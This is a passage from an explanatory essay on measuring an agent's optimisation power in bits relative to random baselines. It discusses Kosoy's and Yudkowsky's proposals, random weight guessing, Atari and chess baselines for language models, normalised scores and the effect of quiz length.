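The second example is a flatworm, the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. Barium chloride destroys its head, but within 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new head and a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10^27 possible combinations. They also suppose that 100,000 stem cells each test one combination every 30 hours. Testing every combination this way would take about 1.9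 × 10^20 years. Dividing that by 37 days and taking the base-10 logarithm gives a K of about 21, or 70 bits.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, because the worm may have had to search through many more genes. Other assumptions raise it. The calculation allows only one successful combination, and if a million worked, K would fall from 21 to 15. It assumes that a cell learns nothing until all ten genes are right. It also counts only the worm's own 37 days, although evolution may have spent millions of years producing the mechanism the worm uses. The 70 bits therefore come mostly from the model of blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K is only as good as that model, and they see it as an advantage that researchers must state their assumptions to use the formula.

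### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, use a similar ratio for a more controversial purpose. They compare the probability p that a random search finds a target with the probability q that a better-informed search finds it, and they call log₂(q/p) active information.

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Someone who tries eight different combinations out of 100,000 has a probability of 0.00008 of opening it, which corresponds to 13.6 bits of difficulty. If a reliable source says that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The hint therefore supplies 5 bits of active information. A false hint supplies a negative amount, because it makes success less likely than it is with random guessing.

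When success is unlikely, making Q attempts also adds about log₂ Q bits, so doubling the attempts from 512 to 1,024 adds one bit.

Feedback on partial progress can help much more. Dembski and Marks discuss a well-known demonstration by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a computer searches for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Guessing the whole line at random from 26 letters and a space would take about 10^40 tries on average, or 133 bits. In the version that Dembski and Marks analyse, the program keeps every correct character and guesses the rest again, so it needs only about 105 rounds. The same kind of feedback would greatly shorten the blind search in the flatworm example.

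The mathematics is simple, but its implications are disputed. Dembski and Marks argue that a search can beat random guessing only if it contains information about the problem, and that it is therefore wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that a designer best explains some features of living things. In a blog post, *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009), he presented the paper as support for that view.

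Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, answer a later version of the argument, which averages over all possible searches. Evolution has two advantages over an average search, and neither requires a designer. Most possible searches ignore fitness or even favour less fit organisms, so evolution is already much better than average once some organisms reproduce more successfully than others. The laws of physics also tend to make small genetic changes have small effects, so improvements often lie close to one another.

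This criticism doesn't change the formula. Active information measures how much better a search does than random guessing, but it can't identify the source of the improvement. In the lock example, the source was a hint that somebody supplied. In other cases it may be the structure of the problem, and the number of bits would be the same.

### Ranking whole strategies

All these measures can give an agent credit for luck if the tester sees only one attempt. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a measure that ranks the agent's whole strategy. It compares the expected utility of the agent's strategy with that of strategies drawn at random from a chosen distribution, or prior:

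g = −log₂ P(EU_random ≥ EU_agent)

EU stands for expected utility, which in the maze is the average score. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* had briefly suggested a similar way to judge a plan, by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to all 128 strategies that fix a turn at each of the seven forks. Sixteen of these strategies lead to each exit. An agent that tosses a coin at every fork on every walk averages 4.5 points. Half of the fixed strategies do at least that well, so the agent gets 1 bit. It still gets 1 bit if it reaches the best exit on its first walk, although the optimisation power of that outcome is 3 bits. The agent with the smudged map also averages 4.5 points and gets 1 bit, while the one that always takes the third-best exit gets 1.42. Kosoy's measure therefore ranks these two agents by their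 average scores.

The measure requires a goal, but the agent's goal may be unknown. Kosoy uses the same probability to infer it. In effect, a goal's score is the number of bits the agent's strategy gets under that goal, minus the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the goal. Goals with higher scores are more plausible. The penalty for length should rule out goals invented to fit the agent's behaviour.

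One objection is that this fails if the prior treats all sequences of actions as equally likely. Suppose a million-bit program could completely describe a brain that chooses between two actions ten million times. Under the goal "act exactly as this brain acts", only one of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences is good enough, so the brain scores ten million bits, or nine million after subtracting the length of the program. A more natural goal, such as staying healthy, might take only 1,000 bits to specify. But many other sequences of actions would keep someone just as healthy, so the brain might score only five million bits under that goal. The absurd goal therefore gets the higher score, which keeps growing as long as the brain keeps acting.

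The usual reply is to use a prior that favours strategies with short programs. A program of about a million bits can copy the brain, so a random strategy from this prior has a probability of at least roughly 2^−1,000,000 of copying it. The absurd goal then scores at most about a million bits, and the length of the goal's own program cancels them out. The goal of staying healthy can still get a high score if no short program achieves it as well as the brain does.

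An earlier proposal by Kosoy builds this idea into its definition of intelligence. An agent's strategy has intelligence g if every strategy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the agent's goal and beliefs together. A goal that just describes the agent's behaviour is about as complex as the agent, so g is about zero.

No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task, so the versions that depend on it remain theoretical. With a simpler prior, such as coin-tosses, and a known goal, such as points in the maze, a tester can estimate Kosoy's measure by trying random strategies. The tester may have to run each strategy many times to estimate its average score.

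### Bits as evidence

*Measuring Optimization Power* also treats a large number of bits as strong evidence that an optimiser, meaning something that steers towards a goal, was at work. The reader who compared the measure with a p-value objected with an example. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a 10-bit result. That result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a random process would do that well only one time in 1,024.

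The reader instead wanted a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if an optimiser was at work divided by its probability if none was.

The reader also noted that the bits would work as evidence if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of them. If the range were 0 to 100 bits, an optimiser would land between 10 and 11 bits one time in 100, while a random process with very many possible outcomes would do so one time in 2,048. The ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of an optimiser, which is respectable evidence but much weaker than 1,024 to 1. Under this assumption, each extra bit doubles the ratio, so more bits always mean stronger evidence.

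The objection is correct, but it applies only when bits are used as evidence that an optimiser was present. If a tester already knows that a chess program made the moves, the bits can still measure how rarely random play would do equally well.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether an algorithm has no optimisation power if the person who wrote it knows where it will end up and so won't find the result surprising. One of them replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be to somebody who believed no optimiser was present, so knowing about the algorithm makes no difference. This works as long as people agree on what would have happened without the algorithm. Another commenter thought that working this out was almost the entire problem.

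### Power and effort

Many objections to optimisation power are about what it leaves out. In one of the first comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader asked how the measure differed from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Another comment described a village idiot who learns the password to a huge, abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve much more than Einstein could, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI that can't affect anything outside its own computer would score zero bits.

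The number of bits also doesn't always reflect the effort involved. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next toss. It gets at most about 1 bit, even if it destroys the coin and then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both buttons take the same effort to press, but the first earns far more bits.

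The most detailed challenge compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either sequence. In the other, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but writing a good song is much harder.

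Yudkowsky replied that people find the identical digits easy because they see the short program at once. Someone who could only try random sequences and learn whether each one passed would find the identical digits harder than the song. On this view, optimisation power measures the size of the target, while impressiveness is more complicated and depends on how people look for solutions. The post makes the same point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, whose programmers did their work once while the machine searched for good moves in every game.

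This reply defends the definition but leaves out part of what people want from a measure of capability. Kosoy's measure restores some of that when the prior favours short programs. A random program is reasonably likely to produce identical digits, so that task scores few bits, while a song may still score many.

The number of attempts is easier to deal with. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion, one participant objected that exhaustive search would always get the highest score. Another answered that the score applies to a particular system with particular hardware and limited time. If an AI will be destroyed in a year and its exhaustive search needs ten, it will achieve nothing and score zero. The first participant accepted this, provided that the tester states the limits, since the same search would get different scores with ten minutes and with ten years.

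Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide by the resources used. According to a summary of the follow-up post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), another option is to divide by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system, which for the flatworm would include its evolution. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), another post in the series, argued that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. On this view, resources matter because an agent could use them for something else, and an agent pursuing its ultimate goal has no other use for them.

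Division also makes a random searcher's score depend on how many tries it makes. With two tries it gains about 1 bit, or half a bit per try. With 1,024 tries it gains about 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per try, which makes it look 50 times less intelligent. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of tries gives about zero in both cases, which is the right answer for random search. Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula does this, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms.

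Even after accounting for the resources an agent uses, the bits don't measure a problem's difficulty. A participant in the 2012 discussion compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. A tester can choose examples of each so that random guessing succeeds equally often, and solving either then represents the same optimisation power. Yet a pocket calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a fast method that solves every satisfiability problem. The calculator even gets a higher search efficiency, K, because it finishes sooner while blind search would take the same effort on either problem.

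## What counts as a random strategy

The coin-tosser in the maze makes a new decision at every fork on every walk. Another random walker could toss the coin once for each of the seven forks before its first walk and then keep to those turns. Each reaches every exit with probability 1/8, so the two are indistinguishable on a single walk, but not over ten. Suppose an agent averages 7 points over ten walks. A walker that tosses afresh each time does at least as well about once in 5,800 attempts, which gives the agent 12.5 bits. A walker that keeps its turns leaves by the same exit every time, so it does at least as well whenever that exit is one of the best two, which happens a quarter of the time and gives the agent only 2 bits.

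Neither walker knows where the prizes are, so both could reasonably be called random. Real tasks have more than two candidate strategies, and the tester has to choose among them.

### Random actions at every step

The most common choice is to pick each available action with equal probability at every step. This takes one line of code and no knowledge of the task. But the tester must decide how long each action lasts before the next is chosen, which matters because random actions tend to cancel out. Someone who steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from the start. If they repeat each choice ten times before choosing again, the typical distance after 100 steps is about 32.

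Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, studied programs that occasionally take random actions to discover what works. Repeating each random action for a random length of time was enough to improve exploration on a large set of tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that random strategies that held each action only briefly were less likely to reach the goal, and that holding every action for 64 steps didn't explore enough to reach it either. How impressive it is for an agent to reach the top therefore depends on how long the random strategy it is compared with holds each action.

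The same thing happens in Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) used three players without skill. Random picks a new joystick action on every frame, Const holds one action for the whole game, and Perturb holds one action 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. In the submarine game Seaquest, Random scored 108, Const 160 and Perturb 451. A human beginner scored 156, which beat Random but was only about a third of Perturb's score. In H.E.R.O., Random did best with 712, while Perturb scored 148 and Const scored 0. In Tennis and two other games, the best unskilled player was one that did nothing, because it never lost a point.

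The scores for Const and Perturb are also the best achieved by any of up to 18 single actions in each game. Picking the best action inflates the score, just as picking the best of many guessers makes that guesser look skilled, so a constant action drawn at random would usually do worse.

### Random legal moves

In a board game most conceivable actions break the rules, so testers usually let the random player choose among the legal moves. This builds some knowledge of the rules into the player. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models each play 30 games of chess against a random player of this kind. The models could get a list of legal moves only by asking for it, and they lost if they repeatedly failed to make requests or reply in the right format. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7 per cent of their games. The random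 player checkmated them in only 2.8 per cent. They lost 71.9 per cent through errors in following the instructions, and most of the rest were draws. For those models, all from 2025 or earlier, the comparison mainly tested whether they could finish a game.

Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, separated the ability to make legal moves from the ability to play well. Lucca wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, so no model could have seen it in training. Its two players build cities and armies on an island. When two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, had to write out their moves, about 98 per cent of their decisions were invalid and they won no games. Lucca then had them choose from a numbered list of legal moves. They made no invalid moves but still lost most of their games against a random player. Llama won 10 per cent of its 50 games and lost 74 per cent, and Ministral won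 2 per cent and lost 94 per cent.

Lucca had predicted that the two models would beat the random player. Replaying the games showed that the models kept ending their turns early. They took 0.9 and 0.4 other actions per turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player. Ending turns early can't be the whole explanation, since a third model, Qwen 7B, took 2.7 actions per turn and still didn't beat random play.

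How much the random player does in a turn depends partly on how the game lists its options. In hexfolk, "end turn" is one item on a list that also contains every possible move of every unit. If the designer had merged each unit's moves into a single option, "move this unit somewhere", then "end turn" would make up a larger share of the list and the random player would do less before stopping. This would change the baseline without changing the rules of the game.

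Choosing legal moves at random is a good strategy in some games. *SocialGym* (2026) rates language models in Elo, the rating system used in chess, on a scale where a random legal player has 1,000 points. The median model rated 205 points above random in games with hidden roles, but only 10 points above it in a group of simple games that includes rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat by much, so a small lead over random there is little evidence of a model's ability.

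Playing against a random opponent is also different from a random-play test, in which the agent and the random player face the same task. Lucca's results include both. Head to head, the random player was clearly better than Llama. But when each played against a script with a few lines of rules, the random player won 2 per cent of 200 games and Llama won none of 50. A player with a true win rate of 2 per cent would win none of 50 games about 36 per cent of the time, so the second comparison doesn't show which of them is better.

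### Random weight guessing

A player that picks actions at random ignores what it sees. The tester can instead pick a random strategy that reacts to the situation, and keep it fixed during play. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this with small neural networks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. Nearly 20 years earlier, Schmidhuber and colleagues had used the same method to show that some popular test problems for another kind of network were trivial.

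The simplest network of this kind receives a few numbers that describe the situation, such as the car's position and speed. For each possible action, it multiplies each number by a weight specific to that action and adds the results, then takes the action with the largest total. In random weight guessing, the tester draws every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and skips the training that would ordinarily adjust the weights.

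Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 networks for each of three architectures: the one just described, with no hidden layers, and two others with one and two hidden layers of four units each. Because the starting conditions vary, they scored each network by its average over 20 episodes, then sorted the networks by score. They did this for five classic control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test problems. All 3 million episodes took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine.

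In CartPole, one of the five tasks, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The highest possible score is 200, and an average of 195 counts as solving the task. More than 3 per cent of the networks without hidden layers solved it. Someone drawing networks at random would therefore need about 33 on average to find one that works, and an agent that only just solves CartPole gets about 5 bits at most. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. Solving CartPole would look like a great achievement if the baseline were instead a player that pushed left or right by coin toss, because such a player ignores which way the pole is leaning and has almost no chance of averaging 195.

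Changing a detail of the networks can matter just as much. Oller and colleagues ran every experiment with and without *bias inputs*, which add a constant to each total regardless of the situation.

In their version of Mountain Car, a player loses one point for every step until the car reaches the top, and the episode stops after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means that the car never got there. Suppose an agent averages −150 over 20 episodes. Among the 10,000 networks with no hidden layers and no bias inputs, the best scored −120.2 and the 99.9th percentile was −144.2, so about ten networks beat the agent by scoring −144.2 or better. At least 1 network in 1,000 therefore does as well as the agent, which gives the agent at most 10 bits, give or take some sampling error.

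With bias inputs, none of the 10,000 networks matched the agent. The best scored −158.1, and the 99.9th percentile was −200. With 95 per cent confidence, the tail probability is below about 3 in 10,000, which gives the agent at least 11.7 bits. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because if these networks matched the agent as often as 1 time in 1,000, all 10,000 would miss in only about one in 22,000 such experiments. The agent's behaviour and average score haven't changed, so the difference comes from the tester's choice of random strategy.

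Oller and colleagues were surprised that bias inputs made networks worse. One likely reason is that the car's speed is a very small input, which a constant can easily outweigh. The network then always pushes the car in the same direction, so the car never builds up speed.

The network's architecture can matter too. In a version of Mountain Car where the driver controls how hard to push, the best network without hidden layers or bias inputs scored about 0, while the top 0.1 per cent of those with two hidden layers scored 73.5 or more. Architecture hardly mattered in Acrobot, where the player swings up a two-part pendulum, and the 99.9th percentiles for all six architectures lay between −81.5 and −79.9.

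Oller and colleagues present their method as objective because it involves no learning algorithm, but it still requires choosing a distribution to draw the weights from. They report that the shape of this distribution hardly matters, having tried both bell curves and uniform distributions. This is partly expected, since doubling every weight changes nothing in a network that has no hidden layers and picks the action with the largest total. But leaving out the bias inputs is the same as drawing their weights from a distribution that always gives zero, so the Mountain Car results show that the choice of distribution can matter a lot.

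### Programs weighted by simplicity

Another option, which Kosoy's measure can use, is to draw short computer programs more often than long ones, giving a program of n bits a probability proportional to 2^−n. This assumes that an agent without skill is more likely to do something simple. "Always turn left" is a shorter program than a list of seven unrelated turns, so a random program would reach the leftmost exit in the maze more than one time in eight. If the best prize were there, finding it would earn fewer than 3 bits.

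The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language with a one-bit instruction that means "take the route to the best exit". In that language the best strategy would have a probability of about 1/2, and carrying it out would score about 1 bit.

The usual defence is that programs in one language can be translated into another. If the translator is c bits long, any program in the old language also runs in the new one with c extra bits. The probability of each strategy, and therefore the tail probability, falls by a factor of at most 2^c. The same argument applies in the other direction, so switching languages can change an agent's score by at most the length of the longer translator. That change may be negligible if the score is in the millions of bits. In the maze, where the highest score is 3 bits, a translator of even a few hundred bits makes the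 guarantee useless.

Legg–Hutter intelligence, a related measure, lacks even this protection. It is the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, so the weighting applies to tasks instead of strategies. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular strategy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. A suitable choice of language gives this environment so much weight that almost any agent does best to conform. They prove that, for any computable strategy, some choice of language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The choice of language can also bring AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest score under the original weighting, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They call the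 measure "entirely subjective".

### The default distribution

All these choices are versions of what *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the default distribution. The commenter who thought that finding it was almost the entire problem gave the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A good measure ought to give more credit for getting a taco in the desert, and it will if the default probability of getting one there is low. But to know that this probability is low, the tester must already understand what makes tacos hard to get in deserts, and we were supposed to use the measure to find out how hard things are.

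Counting all outcomes equally doesn't avoid the problem, as another commenter's joking example shows. If the list contains one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways, anyone who prefers the laws to hold appears to be an excellent optimiser while doing nothing.

That commenter concluded that a measure of optimisation needs a default distribution, and that people who try to avoid choosing one will end up with something equivalent to a choice while pretending it is objective. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes this dependence explicit by defining improbability relative to "some prior measure" of what would happen without optimisation.

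The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes an example of a robot that tidies a room. If its owner believes the room had a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation. If a housemate tidies up one day in four, it counts as only 2 bits. Some readers disliked making the robot's power depend on the owner's beliefs. The reply was that the owner could instead run a controlled experiment by making the same mess twice and putting the robot in the room only once.

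The reply works for the robot because it is obvious what to remove. But switching off a chess program leaves no moves, so the tester has to substitute another player, and no experiment can determine which player that should be. The objection is right that the result depends heavily on this choice, but the number still means something. When a tester publishes the random strategy as a program that anyone can run, "1 in 1,000 of these networks does as well" is a fact about the agent and those networks. Two testers who use different networks get different numbers, and both are right. Reporting the agent's bits without saying which networks it was compared with is misleading.

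### Weaker models as the baseline

*Measuring Optimization Power* points out that people judge an agent against a base level of intelligence, usually their own, and seldom against random noise. A solution that a person sees at once seems unremarkable, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people in 2008 could say AI had made no progress. Programs had become far better than noise but still failed to find solutions that people considered obvious.

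A tester can make the base level explicit by using a weaker model or a simple script as the random strategy. Suppose a random player matches an agent's score once in a million attempts and a weaker model matches it one time in eight. The agent gets 20 bits against random play and 3 bits against the weaker model. The difference of 17 bits is what Dembski and Marks would call the weaker model's active information:

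−log₂ p_random = log₂(p_weak / p_random) − log₂ p_weak

The comparison with the weaker model takes about 800 runs to get a hundred matches, instead of 100 million. It can also separate agents that all beat random play easily. In *RuleSmith* (2026), two language models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters both won every game of a strategy game against a random legal player, so those games can't show which model is better.

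Scripts have the same advantage and cost almost nothing to run. In hexfolk, Lucca also tested two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of text. One beat random play in 80 per cent of its games and the other in all 50. The gap between them was wider against the few-line script, which beat the first in all 50 games, while the second won 40 per cent and lost 54 per cent. The script also won 69 per cent of its games against a program that tried every legal action and kept the one with the best immediate result, apparently because the script followed a coherent plan.

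Chess offers opponents of many strengths. After the games against the random player, Kolasani and colleagues tested the best models against a chess engine with adjustable skill, starting at about 250 Elo. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had won 90 per cent of its games against the random player, and its estimated rating against the engine was 758. *ChessArena* (2025) also includes a random player and Maia-1100, an engine that plays at roughly the level of an average human.

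A weaker baseline is most informative when it differs from the agent only in the part under test. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own best programs to solve a problem. The simplest baseline samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best one. With a budget of $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a purpose-built system, on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that also shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues also estimated the probability that each baseline would match ShinkaEvolve at a given budget, which is a tail probability with independent samples from a language model in place of random play.

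The result suggests that much of the skill came from the language model rather than the elaborate search around it. However, ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, and independent sampling matched a specialised system in only two of ten machine-learning competitions.

The prompt is also part of the strategy. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve expert hints about packing circles into a square, it found the best known bound in all three runs, compared with one of three with a minimal prompt. A tester who gives hints to the agent but not to the baseline will credit the agent with the hint writer's work.

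Many researchers use an earlier version of the same model as the baseline, to measure what further training added. They draw up to several hundred answers from the earlier version and see whether any is correct. On trivia questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap between models before and after reinforcement learning narrowed as the number of samples approached 256. The earlier models could often produce the right answer, but only in a small share of attempts. But on a test of writing formal specifications for programs, *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 33 problems, out of about 300, that the trained model solved but the earlier one did not in 256 samples. On each of those problems, the earlier model's chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2 per cent, so a success is worth at least 6.4 bits. More samples would be needed to determine how much more it is worth.

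For agents that act over many turns, the answer also depends on how many turns they get. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the earlier and trained versions eight attempts at each task. The trained version did much better with plenty of turns, but with few turns its lead shrank, and on some tasks it fell behind. When both versions were shown the same situation in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the trained version chose the better action only 42.8 per cent of the time. After a mistake was deliberately inserted, it did so 65.7 per cent of the time. Much of what it had learned was how to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

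Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the earlier version was to produce the trained version's behaviour. Taken singly, the trained version's actions were only slightly less probable under the earlier version than the earlier version's own actions. These small differences added up over a whole successful attempt. The logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities reached about 228, which is a factor of roughly 10^99 if the logarithm is natural. This figure is for one exact sequence of words, including the model's reasoning, so it is not evidence of hundreds of bits of optimisation power. A tail probability would have to include all the ways the earlier version might succeed, and there might be a great many.

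Unlike coin-tossing, a weaker model is a baseline whose zero point moves over time, because a model that counts as weak today would have been impressive a few years ago. Each time testers replace the baseline with a better model, every agent's score falls. A weaker model also has its own tendencies and weaknesses, so an agent can earn many bits on a task just because the baseline model misinterprets the instructions.

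A weaker model is also not always better than random play. In hexfolk, the random player won 74 per cent of its games against Llama 3.1 8B, so it would have looked skilled if Lucca's tester had used that model as the baseline. Testers can guard against this by running the weaker model against random play first.

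## Whether the numbers can be compared across tasks

An agent's scores in a maze, a quiz and a submarine game are in different units. Converting them to bits gives them a common unit, in which 10 bits always means that a random strategy would do at least as well about once in a thousand attempts. But a result that rare may take great skill on one task and very little on another.

### Ranks and units

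The argument for comparing bits starts from the fact that ranks don't depend on the units of the score. Suppose the eight exits of the maze were worth 1, 4, 9, ..., 64 points instead of 1 to 8. The agent that left by the second-best exit would still rank second of eight, and its tail probability would still be 1/4. Any change of scale f that keeps the outcomes in the same order leaves the tail probability unchanged, because f(S_random) ≥ f(s_agent) exactly when S_random ≥ s_agent.

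Some other measures in bits lack this property. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities, which represent how good each outcome is, into probabilities. Each extra unit of utility makes an outcome twice as probable. One action's advantage over another, in bits, is then the difference between their expected utilities. Doubling every utility doubles this advantage, even though the agent still prefers the same gambles.

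MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) address a similar fault in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and always walks towards it. An older method assumes that the mouse chooses better options more often, and much better options much more often. If the observer doubles the value of the cheese, this method predicts the mouse's choice more confidently and rates the mouse as more goal-directed, although it behaves the same. MacDermott and colleagues let the assumed level of rationality vary, so that halving it cancels the doubling. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change their measure. Ranks also stay the same under less regular changes, such as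 squaring positive scores.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have used ranks for this reason. Dabney (2014), in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, scored learning programs by "policy percentile", the share of randomly chosen strategies that do no better than the program. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, say this measure has the unique advantage of scaling scores by how hard they are to reach through random search. They also point out that most random strategies do badly, so nearly every trained program gets a percentile close to 1. Taking the logarithm of the share of random strategies that beat the program spreads these scores out, so percentiles of 0.999 and 0.999999 become about 10 and 20 bits.

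### Normalised scores

Most researchers use a different method to put tasks on one scale. They compute a normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Normalising sets the score for random play to 0 and the human's score to 1. Some researchers use an expert program in place of the human. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the normalised score by 1,000. It gives the usual reason for normalising, which is that a score of 50 might be excellent on one task and poor on another.

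A normalised score doesn't change if a tester multiplies all the points by the same positive number or adds the same number to each. It does change under other rescalings, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. In the original maze, a random walker averages 4.5 points. If the human always takes the best exit, the agent at the 7-point exit gets 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. If the prizes are squared, it gets 0.61. If the best exit pays 8,000 points instead of 8, the random average rises to 1,003.5 and the agent's normalised score falls to −0.14, which makes it look worse than random even though its rank is the same in all three mazes.

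The size of the gaps between scores sometimes matters, and ranks discard it. Someone who cares about the 8,000 points should prefer a coin-tosser, which wins them one time in eight, to an agent that never does. Ranks make more sense when the points are arbitrary, as in many video games.

The reference performer also determines how much a raw point in each task adds to an average across tasks. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) uses an expert as the reference in three games and averages the normalised scores. In Spread, random play scores −79.14 and the expert −28.46. In Adversary, they score −13.26 and −1.75. The gap is more than four times as wide in Spread, so one point in Adversary adds as much to the average as more than four points in Spread. This weighting is fair only if the expert is about equally good at both games.

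Changing the human reference scores can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose random play scores 0 on two tasks, one agent scores 1 on the first task and 10 on the second, and another agent scores 10 and 1. If the human reference scores are 1 and 10, the first agent's normalised scores average 1 and the second agent's average 5.05. If the human reference scores are 10 and 1, the averages swap. Jordan and colleagues describe this as a critical flaw of averaging score ratios.

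An early study of Atari games shows how badly a reference score can distort comparisons between games. Bellemare and colleagues first divided each program's score by the average score of random play, using no human scores. In Freeway, where random play scores close to zero, learning programs that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program got above 1. They also tried a scale set by the best and worst of 37 unskilled players. On that scale, one program had a far higher average than the rest, but only because of its score in a single game, Zaxxon. Human scores are also a flawed reference, because people often play without trying to maximise the score.

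### What random actions are worth

Normalised scores use random play as a common starting point for every task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the value of random action varies too much between environments to be used this way. In Minecraft, a player that acts at random hardly changes the world, so the result is only slightly worse than having no player. In other environments, random actions could change everything and cause great damage.

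Marklund and colleagues were looking for reference points to define a catastrophe, not to measure capability. They wanted one value for a world without the AI and a much lower one for a world that has lost the benefits of human activity. Random action could resemble either world, depending on the environment, so they rejected it for both.

The same variation affects capability scores. Suppose a power station earns 95 points if nobody touches the controls and 100 with a human operator, while random button-pressing shuts it down and earns 0. An agent that does nothing would get a normalised score of 0.95 on this task but about 0 in Minecraft.

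Bits have the same problem. Suppose a random player picks one of ten controls every minute, only one of them does nothing, and pressing any other shuts the station down. The random player will leave the station alone for 100 minutes with probability 10^−100, so an agent that does nothing earns 332 bits for avoiding failures that take no ability to avoid. A tester can allow for this by running an agent that does nothing alongside the random one.

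### Length

An agent answers yes-or-no questions and gets 60 per cent of them right. A random guesser gets 50 per cent on average. The agent's skill never changes, but its tail probability depends heavily on the number of questions:

| Questions | Correct | Tail probability | Bits | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.028 | 5.1 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1.4 × 10^−10 | 32.8 | 0.033 |
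| 10,000 | 6,000 | about 10^−89 | 296 | 0.030 |

The agent's p-value is fairly small after 100 questions and extremely small after 1,000. The drop correctly reflects the growing evidence that the agent beats chance, but it is misleading as a measure of skill. A better agent that gets 16 out of 20 right has a tail probability of 0.006, or 7.4 bits, which is less than a quarter of what the weaker agent gets on the 1,000-question quiz.

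Dividing by the number of questions helps, but the values in the last column still fall as the quiz gets longer, so the agent looks better on short quizzes. The values approach a limit of about 0.029.

The agent's score also varies around 60 per cent. On a 100-question quiz, it could easily get 55 or 65 right, each about one standard deviation from its average. The tail probability would be 0.18 for 55 and 0.0018 for 65, a range of roughly 2 to 9 bits for the same agent on the same kind of quiz.

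### Ceilings

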